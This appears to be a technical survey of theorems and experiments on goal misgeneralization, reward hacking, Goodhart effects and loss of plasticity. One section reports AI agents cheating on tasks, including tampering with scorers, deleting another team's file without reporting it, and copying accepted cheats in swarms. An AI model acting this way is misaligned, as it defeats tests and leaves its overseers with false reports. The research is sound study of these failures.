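Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved two theorems about goals in the proper sense in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Both depend on the same gap between the optimum and what training reaches. In one of their examples, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Each maze is a level. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. The theorems concern the expected return on the intended goal, which the first theorem assumes is between 0 and 1.

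A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing, for some constant C, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Moving the cheese away from the corner usually makes a level distinguishing. But if walls cut the cheese off completely, every policy gets zero return on the intended goal, so the level is still non-distinguishing.

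Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and β the larger share in deployment. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it finds one whose expected return is within ε of the maximum. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than βC of the return on the intended goal.

The proof uses a policy that is best for the proxy goal in every level but loses more than C on the intended goal in distinguishing levels. The definitions guarantee that such a policy exists. In training, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its expected loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels. For example, if α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, the policy is within 0.01 of the best training score but loses more than 0.9 in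 deployment.

The proof specifies behaviour separately for each level and doesn't rely on how networks generalize, so it shows only that misgeneralization may occur.

By the same arithmetic, a policy within ε of the best training return loses at most ε/α on average in the distinguishing levels it trains on. If training maximised expected return exactly, ε would be 0, and the policy would play perfectly in every level with any chance of appearing in training. Similarly, flipped cases in the linear example make up only 0.001 of the data, so each can have a squared error of 2.56 even though the average over all the data is just 0.00256.

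### Training against the largest regret

Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. An adversary, in practice a second algorithm, chooses the mix of levels that maximizes the current policy's expected regret. The aim is to find a policy that makes this maximum as small as possible. If a policy ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the cheese away from the corner.

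According to the theorem, a policy within ε of the best value of this objective also comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy observes which level it is in, so a single policy can play optimally in all of them. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of this value has an expected regret of at most ε on any mix of levels that the adversary could choose.
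3. The deployment mix is one of those, so the policy loses at most ε in deployment.

The proxy goal does not appear in the proof, so developers need not know it in advance. The theorem only limits how much return the agent loses, so an agent could still follow a proxy wherever this lowers its return by less than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse: only policies of this kind come within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels.

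The first step can fail if the policy cannot observe the level, because some regret may then be unavoidable. Suppose cheese worth 1 is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one. Whatever the mouse does, its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. Reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels then doesn't improve the training objective, even in levels where the cheese is visible, so the guarantee is weaker. The second step requires the adversary to find the worst mix of levels. If the regret of the mix it finds is up to η below the maximum, the guaranteed bound on loss rises from ε to ε + η. The third step requires the deployment levels to be among those the adversary can choose. Finally, the reward has to be right in the rare levels that distinguish the two goals, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may misspecify it there.

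The objective also has to be regret. An adversary that minimised the agent's return could choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Regret in such a maze is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret avoids it.

### Three grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games, the first of which, Cheese in the Corner, is the example above. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is on a dish during most of training but away from it in the test, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key makes sense in most training levels, which have 3 keys and 10 chests, but wastes time in the test levels, which have 10 keys and 3 chests.

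The researchers compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed mix in which the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. One regret-based method, a form of prioritized level replay, keeps a stock of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. The other, ACCEL, also creates similar levels by making small random changes to those in the stock. Both methods require a value for the best possible return in a level. Some runs used the highest return the agent had achieved there, and others used an exact value from a graph algorithm.

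| Case of misgeneralization | Premise that failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training with less than about 10% distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or less than about 1% in Cheese on a Dish | Exact maximisation of expected return |
| Regret-based training with still rarer distinguishing levels | A near-optimal adversary, since it seldom came across these levels |
| Regret-based training with no distinguishing levels and no way to create them | Deployment levels among those the adversary can choose |
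| ACCEL with estimated regret in Keys and Chests, which did worse than ordinary training | A near-optimal adversary, since its regret estimates were biased |

In most cases the regret-based methods behaved as we would expect from the theorem. They trained on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the original mix, and in Cheese in the Corner all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when distinguishing levels made up only 1% of that mix. ACCEL with exact regret generalized correctly in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. When the researchers let ACCEL's random changes turn non-distinguishing levels into distinguishing ones, it could prevent misgeneralization even when the original mix had no distinguishing levels.

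Results in Keys and Chests depended heavily on the regret estimate. With only three chests in a level, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance, so the highest return so far was well below what was possible. This made regret in these levels look small, and the adversary chose them too rarely. ACCEL did well in the same game with exact regret. Nothing else differed between the two versions, so the estimate must have caused the problem.

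The thresholds for ordinary training are specific to these games. In the earlier CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. Theorem 1 does not predict any of these figures, because ε depends on how close a training run gets to the optimum. Ordinary training became slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish when it ran for much longer, as we would expect if it were still moving towards an optimum that excludes the failure.

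### When training never distinguishes the goals

Theorem 2 requires an adversary that can find distinguishing levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers training that contains no such levels. The paper is about getting an AI system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers cannot check, but it begins with a lemma about goals in general.

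Suppose the intended goal and a proxy goal have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some new situation every policy that is best for the proxy does very badly on the intended goal. Then a training process that may return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that misgeneralizes. To prove this lemma, consider an agent that acts optimally for the proxy in every situation. Its behaviour in training is also optimal for the intended goal, so the process may return it. In the new situation, it capably pursues the proxy and does very badly on the intended goal.

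In Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, misgeneralization is possible because training is imperfect, but this lemma applies even if training is perfect. Minimax regret would not help either if the adversary could use only the training situations, because the misgeneralizing agent has no regret in any of them.

The lemma depends mainly on the premise that training may return any optimal agent. Friedl and colleagues call a process indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. Real training is more likely to return some optimal agents than others. If we remove the flipped cases from the linear example, all weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly, including (1, 0), but gradient descent from zero always ends at (0.2, 0.4). If the proxy had been 0.1x instead of 2x, it would have ended near (0.99, 0.10) and answered 0.98 in a flipped case, which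 is nearly right. The lemma applies equally to both versions, but only the 2x proxy leads to harmful reliance on the proxy.

Langosco and colleagues had argued that when a proxy exists, the outcome depends mostly on such preferences, known as inductive biases, which are hard to predict. One of their agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of trials, so it preferred colour to shape. Brown and Young's agents, which also learned from images of mazes, generally gave more weight to shape.

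Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. Suppose an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, and every label in training is right. The agent may learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These give different answers only when the code has errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. If training does not favor one agent over another when both are optimal in training, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer.

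If the engineer already makes predictable mistakes during training, every optimal agent imitates the engineer, but then the fault lies in the reward. Despite its title, the paper proves a no-guarantee result about training processes that do not distinguish between agents that behave identically in training. A method that inspected agents' internal workings could distinguish between them, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such methods.

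### Evidence from language models

Researchers have seen related behaviour in language models, though it is less clear which theorem applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The report attributes this to a faulty goal, and the result fits the case of an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training.

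Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as giving harmful advice, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this effect alongside goal misgeneralization. The narrow examples fit both a narrow habit and a general one, much as the CoinRun levels fit two goals. But in emergent misalignment the training examples are bad, so there may be no correct intended goal for the model to learn.

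A closer comparison comes from *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can break a language model's contextual privacy, its sense of which information is appropriate to share in which setting. This would be goal misgeneralization only if the model were competently pursuing another goal, but it might just have lost a skill. A test like Brown and Young's, which checks whether choices in many new situations fit one set of preferences, could help distinguish the two.

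The context in which a model sees ambiguous data can also affect what it learns from them. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), eliciting a trait from a language model during training can suppress the trait at test time. If developers can use this method to influence which of several equally successful models they get, their training lacks the indifference that Friedl and colleagues' lemma requires.

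Goal misgeneralization is more serious in language models that act as agents over many steps, because a small difference between the intended and learned goals can affect many actions before anyone notices. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that scoring each step of a model's reasoning, a common form of closer supervision, has been tested mainly on mathematics. Those tests do not show that step-by-step scoring would reveal an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

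Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret training to become more useful as AI systems improve, because more capable systems should also make better adversaries. Their results in Keys and Chests suggest that this depends on an accurate estimate of regret. ACCEL is the more flexible of the two regret-based methods, and its flexibility seems to have made it perform worse when the estimate was biased. For an open-ended task such as running a software project, nobody has a graph algorithm to compute the best possible return, so a stronger adversary might only get better at exploiting errors in the estimate.

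## Why no imperfect proxy reward is safe over all policies

Minimax regret can keep an agent from learning the wrong goal only if the reward is correct. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every imperfect proxy is hackable over the set of all policies. A developer's concern should depend on how much true reward an agent can lose and how often training leads to such a loss. The theorem quantifies neither, but later work provides some figures under additional assumptions.

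### Which pairs of rewards are hackable

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Ties do not count as hacking, so a proxy and the true reward may still be an unhackable pair when the proxy gives two policies equal value and the true reward does not.

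Whether the cleaning robot's proxy is hackable depends on the exact rewards and on what the robot can do. Its owner values three rooms equally, and rewarding only the attic gives a hackable pair. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom gives an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it. No selection of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Suppose instead that the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. This pair is also unhackable, but it becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns 2 on the proxy and has a true value of 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 and has a true value of 3.

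Even proxies that are safe over deterministic policies become hackable once policies can be random. In the example where the owner values all rooms equally but rewards only the attic and bedroom, suppose one robot tosses a coin each day, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. It averages 0.5 on both rewards. Another robot always cleans only the kitchen, which earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the coin-tossing robot above the kitchen robot, and the true reward reverses that order, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

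### The theorem and its proof

Skalse and colleagues prove a result (Theorem 1) for any environment with finitely many states and actions: if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. A reward is trivial on a set if it gives every policy there the same return, and two rewards are equivalent on a set if they rank its policies in the same order. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all policies whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

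Many sets meet this condition, including the set of all policies, the set of policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that choose one action with at least 99% probability in every state. A developer therefore cannot restore the guarantee by considering only competent agents or nearly deterministic ones.

The proof describes each policy by its visit counts. The count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The expected return is then

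J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

so it is linear in the visit counts, and the rewards are the weights. The proof has four steps:

1. Treat the visit counts of each policy as a point in space. Because return is linear, the points with the same true return form a flat surface, and so do the points with the same proxy return.
2. Choose a policy inside the open set. Small changes to its action probabilities can move its point in any direction that visit counts allow.
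3. If the two flat surfaces through this point differ, some direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A small step in that direction produces a hackable pair. The same happens if the surfaces coincide but the two returns increase on opposite sides.
4. For unhackable rewards, the surfaces must therefore coincide and the returns must increase on the same side. Flat surfaces that coincide near one point coincide everywhere, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

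The last step is where linearity matters most, because it turns agreement among a few similar policies into agreement among all of them.

### A hackable pair that does little harm

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions. Their true rewards are (0, 1, 2) and their proxy rewards are (0, 1.1, 2), so the proxy is wrong only in overvaluing the second action by 0.1. The policy is a list of three probabilities. Now shift those probabilities in proportion to

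(−0.48, 1, −0.52)

For each unit of this shift, the proxy return changes by 1.1 − 1.04 = 0.06 and the true return by 1 − 1.04 = −0.04. An agent that starts with equal probabilities and moves half a unit ends at about (0.09, 0.83, 0.07). Its proxy return rises from 1.03 to 1.06 while its true return falls from 1 to 0.98, so the pair is hackable, as the theorem requires.

Yet both rewards have the same best action, so an agent that fully maximises the proxy also gets the most true reward. Partial optimisation can do only limited harm. The proxy return exceeds the true return by 0.1 times the probability of the second action, so any loss of true return from a change that raises the proxy return must be less than 0.1. This limit is 5% of the gap between the best and worst actions.

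Training doesn't have to cause even this small loss. Steepest ascent on the proxy, starting from equal probabilities, mainly moves probability from the first action to the third. Once the first action's probability reaches zero, the remaining probability moves from the second action to the third. The true return rises throughout.

The definition also counts pairs of policies that matter little in practice. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. A policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty has a low proxy return and a very high true return, which is enough to make the rewards hackable. However, the robot is very unlikely to find this policy. Skalse and colleagues are more concerned about simple policies with high true reward and low proxy reward. An agent could reach these early in training, when the proxy still seems trustworthy, and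 then move away from them.

Experiments are needed to find out how often optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and others, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

### The escape through finite sets of policies

Theorem 1 does not apply to a finite list of policies, because no policy on the list has neighbours in every direction. For such lists, Skalse and colleagues proved a more hopeful theorem, that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually turn the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must eventually swap places in the ranking, and they have to tie before they swap. The reward at the first tie ranks some policies equally that the true reward ranked differently, but it doesn't reverse the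 order of any two. If the agent in the three-action example could not randomise, (0, 0, 2) would be one such proxy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this theorem needs another premise. The original version required only that at least two policies on the list have different visit counts. But if the list has exactly two policies, a proxy can only keep their order (equivalent), reverse it (hackable) or make them tie (trivial). The same problem arises whenever all the visit counts lie on one line. Suppose the policies are "always take the first action", "always take the third" and "toss a coin between them". The coin-tossing policy always earns the average of the other two, so a proxy that ties any two of them ties all three. The corrected theorem excludes such lists, which is a minor change because most lists of three or more policies have visit counts that don't lie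 on one line.

This exception is hard to use in practice. The construction starts from the true reward, which the designer has been unable to write down. It also guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, so a particular proxy may still be hackable. Rewarding the robot only for the attic was hackable even with just eight possible policies. Language models choose each token at random according to probabilities that training adjusts in small steps, so Theorem 1 describes them better than the finite version does.

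### Planning with a wrong model of the world

An agent with the right reward can still go wrong if it plans with a faulty world model. A world model predicts which state will follow each action. For example, a driving agent whose world model leaves out ice may rank fast driving above slow driving when slow driving is better on the real road. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two world models exploitable if, under the same reward, one policy is better than another in the first model but worse in the second.

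This looks like hackability with world models in place of rewards, but the earlier proof does not carry over. Under two rewards, a policy has one set of visit counts, and both returns are linear in them. Under two world models, the same policy has two different sets of visit counts. Return is also nonlinear in the probabilities that make up a world model. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a good state, stays there with probability q, and earns nothing once it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is

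1/(1 − 0.9q)

Raising q from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.8 to the return, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 8.2.

The new proof instead uses the fact that return is always a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the gradients of return under the two world models, the directions in which each return rises fastest, differ at some policy, then a small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the models are exploitable. If the gradients point the same way throughout an open set of policies, the two models rank all policies the same way, because the values of such a ratio in a small region determine its values everywhere. Any two world models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are therefore exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. The argument uses only the two return functions, so it also proves the theorem about rewards.

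Restricting the policies to a finite set does not solve the problem in general. The paper constructs a task with three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order, so no pair of world models can be both unexploitable and non-equivalent. A wrong world model could not mislead an agent in that task, so the counterexample shows only that the existence theorem for rewards has no direct counterpart for world models.

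The same paper then adds a measure of size. It calls two world models ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε in both directions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any state and action, measured by total variation distance. No disagreement exceeds ε if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ, is at most

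H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, so a horizon about ten times as long requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The result depends mainly on the error bound holding in every state, including states the agent has rarely or never visited.

### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for one form of this, in which the true return rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy harder.

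The visit counts of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Steepest ascent on the proxy moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then continues along that face. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90° and the path starts inside the solid, the true return rises until the path hits the first face. After the turn, the true return may rise or fall.

For an agent with three actions, the solid is a triangle. The table shows steepest ascent for two proxies when the true rewards are (0, 1, 2).

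| Stage | True return, proxy (0, 1.1, 2) | True return, proxy (0, 2.1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First action's probability reaches zero | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Both proxies are hackable, but only the one that rates the second action at 2.1 causes the true reward to fall. Its angle with the true reward is about 32°, compared with about 3° for the other proxy.

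To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues sampled pairs of rewards in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. That share depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it does not estimate the risk for a language model, but it confirms that hackable pairs often cause no fall, even under strong optimisation.

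The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. If a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy return gained per unit of distance in visit counts drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward, measured without any part that cannot affect the ranking of policies. With a bound of 35°, the rule stops training on the harmful proxy at the turn, where the true return is 1.49. Training continues until the true return falls back to 1 if the developer uses an incorrect bound of 2°.

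Because the rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, it can stop training too early. A bound of 35° would also stop training on the harmless proxy at the turn, leaving a true return of 1.65 instead of 2. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The result depends on a valid upper bound on the angle, which a developer could estimate from expensive expert judgements of the true reward, if they are available.

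### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation in another way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the language model as it was before this training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

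KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the base model's probability of output x and P(x) is the new model's.

According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), whether this penalty protects the true reward depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. In the paper, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the base model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. When the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy may have no higher average true reward than the base model.

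For example, suppose the base model's output has a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A reward above 10,000 then occurs once in a trillion outputs. A new policy produces such outputs once in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average proxy reward is higher by more than 10, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.02. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it gains at least as much with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the probability of a reward above t were e^(−t), which is light-tailed, either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10.

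If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. This theorem is encouraging, but Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate its independence assumption.

In tests of two open reward models, the rewards looked roughly bell-shaped, and therefore light-tailed, for a small model given random text and for a medium-sized one given 16,000 outputs from a chat model. The medium-sized model's scores on random text were harder to classify. The tests also included a search for text with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best text from that search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is too little to justify the divergence.

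Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward sources may have heavier tails. Even then, their theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. A model with a limited context window has finitely many inputs, so its rewards are already bounded, but the bound may be too high to help.

### Proxies that start out correlated with the true reward

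Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, changed the definition of reward hacking. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under some familiar kind of behaviour, which the paper represents as a base policy. They call a function a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy makes the true return lower than the base policy's. Unlike hackability, this definition does not depend on how the two rewards rank policies in general, only on how the trained policy compares with the base policy.

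In one example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward penalises total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When an agent optimised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model from human feedback.

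They also proved a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Measure all gains over the base policy in standard deviations of the per-step reward under that policy. Then

gain in true return ≥ [gain in proxy return − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. For each state-action pair, it takes the squared change in the share of visits and divides it by the base policy's share, then sums the results. The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder can add at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy return, so any larger gain must come partly from the true reward.

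For example, suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy return rises by 0.5. If χ² is 0.25, the true return rises by at least 0.25. If χ² is 1, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any improvement. The guarantee therefore requires a strong enough correlation and a small enough change in the visits. A developer who doesn't know the true reward also has to estimate r.

Measuring distance with χ² divergence blocks the trick that defeats the KL penalty. Raising an output's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of about 0.02 but a χ² divergence of about a million. In all the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, penalising changes in visits worked better than the usual penalty on changes in action probabilities. The χ² version was also less sensitive to penalty strength than the KL version.

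### Accurate reward models that still mislead

Training a reward model to predict the true reward accurately only partly avoids these problems. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) proves that, for a given distribution of test data, a low enough expected error guarantees that a policy optimized using the reward model has low regret under the true reward. But for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which the policy can have high regret.

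Suppose the three actions have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but learned rewards of 3, 1 and 2. If the first action makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error is only 0.003. Yet an agent that maximises the learned reward always takes the first action and gets 0 instead of 2. An average error of 0.001 on the same data would prevent this, because the model could then overrate the first action by at most 1. But if the first action were ten times rarer, a model with the same average error of 0.001 could overrate it by 10.

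So the outcome depends on whether the data sufficiently cover the actions that the optimised policy will take, but optimisation changes which actions those are. The paper proves that similar problems remain when developers penalise departures from a base policy. This is consistent with the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, which guarantees an improvement only when the correlation is strong enough for how far the policy moves from the base policy.

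### How often current agents cheat

In tests, deployed models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

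According to Faisal, the tests count tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Theorem 1 cannot explain why one model cheats almost eighty times as often as another, because it does not depend on how developers train their agents. The quantitative theories could in principle distinguish between the models, but applying them would require facts about each developer's training that we cannot infer from a cheating rate, such as how closely the rewards correlated with what the developer wanted.

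Cheating in a test also differs from hackability, which is a property of a pair of rewards. Gray Swan counts runs in which an agent violates the intent of a task. An agent may cheat out of a habit it learned in training, even if the test gives it no reward.

Reward hacking rates can vary just as widely for the same models in different circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the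 others.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents were given one with no record of other agents' submissions, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore greatly underestimate how often they will cheat as a team.

Measured rates also depend on what the testers can detect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something explicitly forbidden by the rules. An automated monitor reads each agent's reasoning and actions but may miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. All five leading models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.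 When testers asked afterwards, the models acknowledged less than half the time that this was wrong, so asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on human inspectors or AI judges. It also tests whether instructions can discourage cheating when their writer has not foreseen the particular loophole.

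## How to find which missing ingredient matters

When a deep network shows something that a theorem rules out in a toy model, any difference between the two could be the cause. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by building models in between. In an ablation, they add or remove a single ingredient and check whether the phenomenon appears or disappears. In an interpolation, they increase an ingredient gradually and record where the phenomenon appears, as Kumar and colleagues did for grokking by varying a factor α that multiplies the network's output.

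Researchers have carried this method furthest for loss of plasticity, from a theorem about linear models to a remedy for deep networks and tests of that remedy. Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn new tasks after training on many earlier ones. It isn't an alignment failure, and it differs from forgetting because the network may still do the old tasks well.

*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) compares networks that differ only in their activation function, the function applied between layers. The networks learned labels for 1,280 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The researchers then repeatedly shuffled the labels, so the networks had to learn new answers for the same images. Networks with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or leaky ReLU, which only shrinks them,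 learned the first few tasks well but eventually did worse than a multi-layer network with no nonlinearity. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, kept learning on these images but not on the full MNIST set.

The comparison also counted against several popular explanations of why networks stop learning. Weight updates grew in the leaky ReLU networks, contrary to the explanation that learning stops because updates shrink. The tanh networks kept learning even though their units came to carry fewer independent signals, and preventing this with a penalty in the leaky ReLU networks did not stop their decline. Both results count against the explanation that networks stop learning because their units carry fewer independent signals.

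### Why linear models keep learning

*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado, 2024) proves that a linear model can go on fitting new tasks indefinitely. The theorem's three main premises are that the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction), that the best weights for every task lie within a fixed distance of zero, and that each task lasts for enough steps.

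The reasoning is simple:

1. Under strong convexity, each small gradient step shrinks the distance to the current task's best weights by at least a fixed factor. A whole task therefore multiplies that distance by at most some number ρ below 1.
2. The best weights for two tasks are at most 2D apart. A new task therefore starts at most 2D from its best weights, plus whatever distance the last task left over.
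3. If the starting weights are also within D of zero, the distance left at the end of a task never exceeds 2Dρ/(1 − ρ), no matter how many tasks came before.

For example, if each task shrinks the distance to its best weights a hundredfold, the model always ends within about 0.02D of them, however many tasks came before.

The premises are only roughly true in practice. Some pixels at the corners of MNIST images are always black, so changing the weights attached to them doesn't change the loss. This does no harm because those weights never affect the training predictions. In classification, the best weights can be infinitely large, so the theorem restricts the weights to a bounded region.

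A second theorem covers deep diagonal linear networks, in which each layer multiplies each input by a separate factor. The network therefore multiplies each input by the product of its factors across all layers. The gradient for each factor contains the product of all the others, so if two factors are zero at once, every gradient is zero and learning stops permanently. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that factors with different starting values never become equal, so two factors cannot both be zero at once after a random start. They concluded that such a network converges on each task in a sequence under the same conditions as on a single task.

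This guarantee is weaker than the one for linear models, because the proof does not limit how close to the trap a network can come. Suppose a network multiplies two factors that start at 1.025 and 0.975, and its target switches back and forth between 1 and −1. The loss is half the squared error, the step size is 0.01, and each task runs until the network has converged. After each switch the product must pass through zero, where both factors are small and learning is slow. Each step also makes the factors slightly more equal in size, so each crossing takes longer than the last. Getting within 0.1 of a new target takes about 440 steps at first, 1,070 after 100 switches and 2,800 after 200. If each task had a fixed number of steps, the network would eventually fail to reach the new target in time. However, I chose these targets to cause this slowdown, and experiments on ordinary data have gone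 better.

### Separating nonlinear learning from nonlinear functions

A deep linear network is a useful intermediate case because only its learning dynamics are nonlinear. If it lost plasticity as ReLU networks do, the cause could be the way layers multiply one another during training. Lewandowski and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers on digits whose labels they randomised every 100 passes through the data. They chose images that a linear model could classify perfectly, given enough time.

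The linear networks kept learning at every depth, and some extra depth helped them. The ReLU networks were far more accurate on the first few tasks, but at every depth they eventually became less accurate than the linear network. Nonlinear learning dynamics were therefore not enough to cause this decline.

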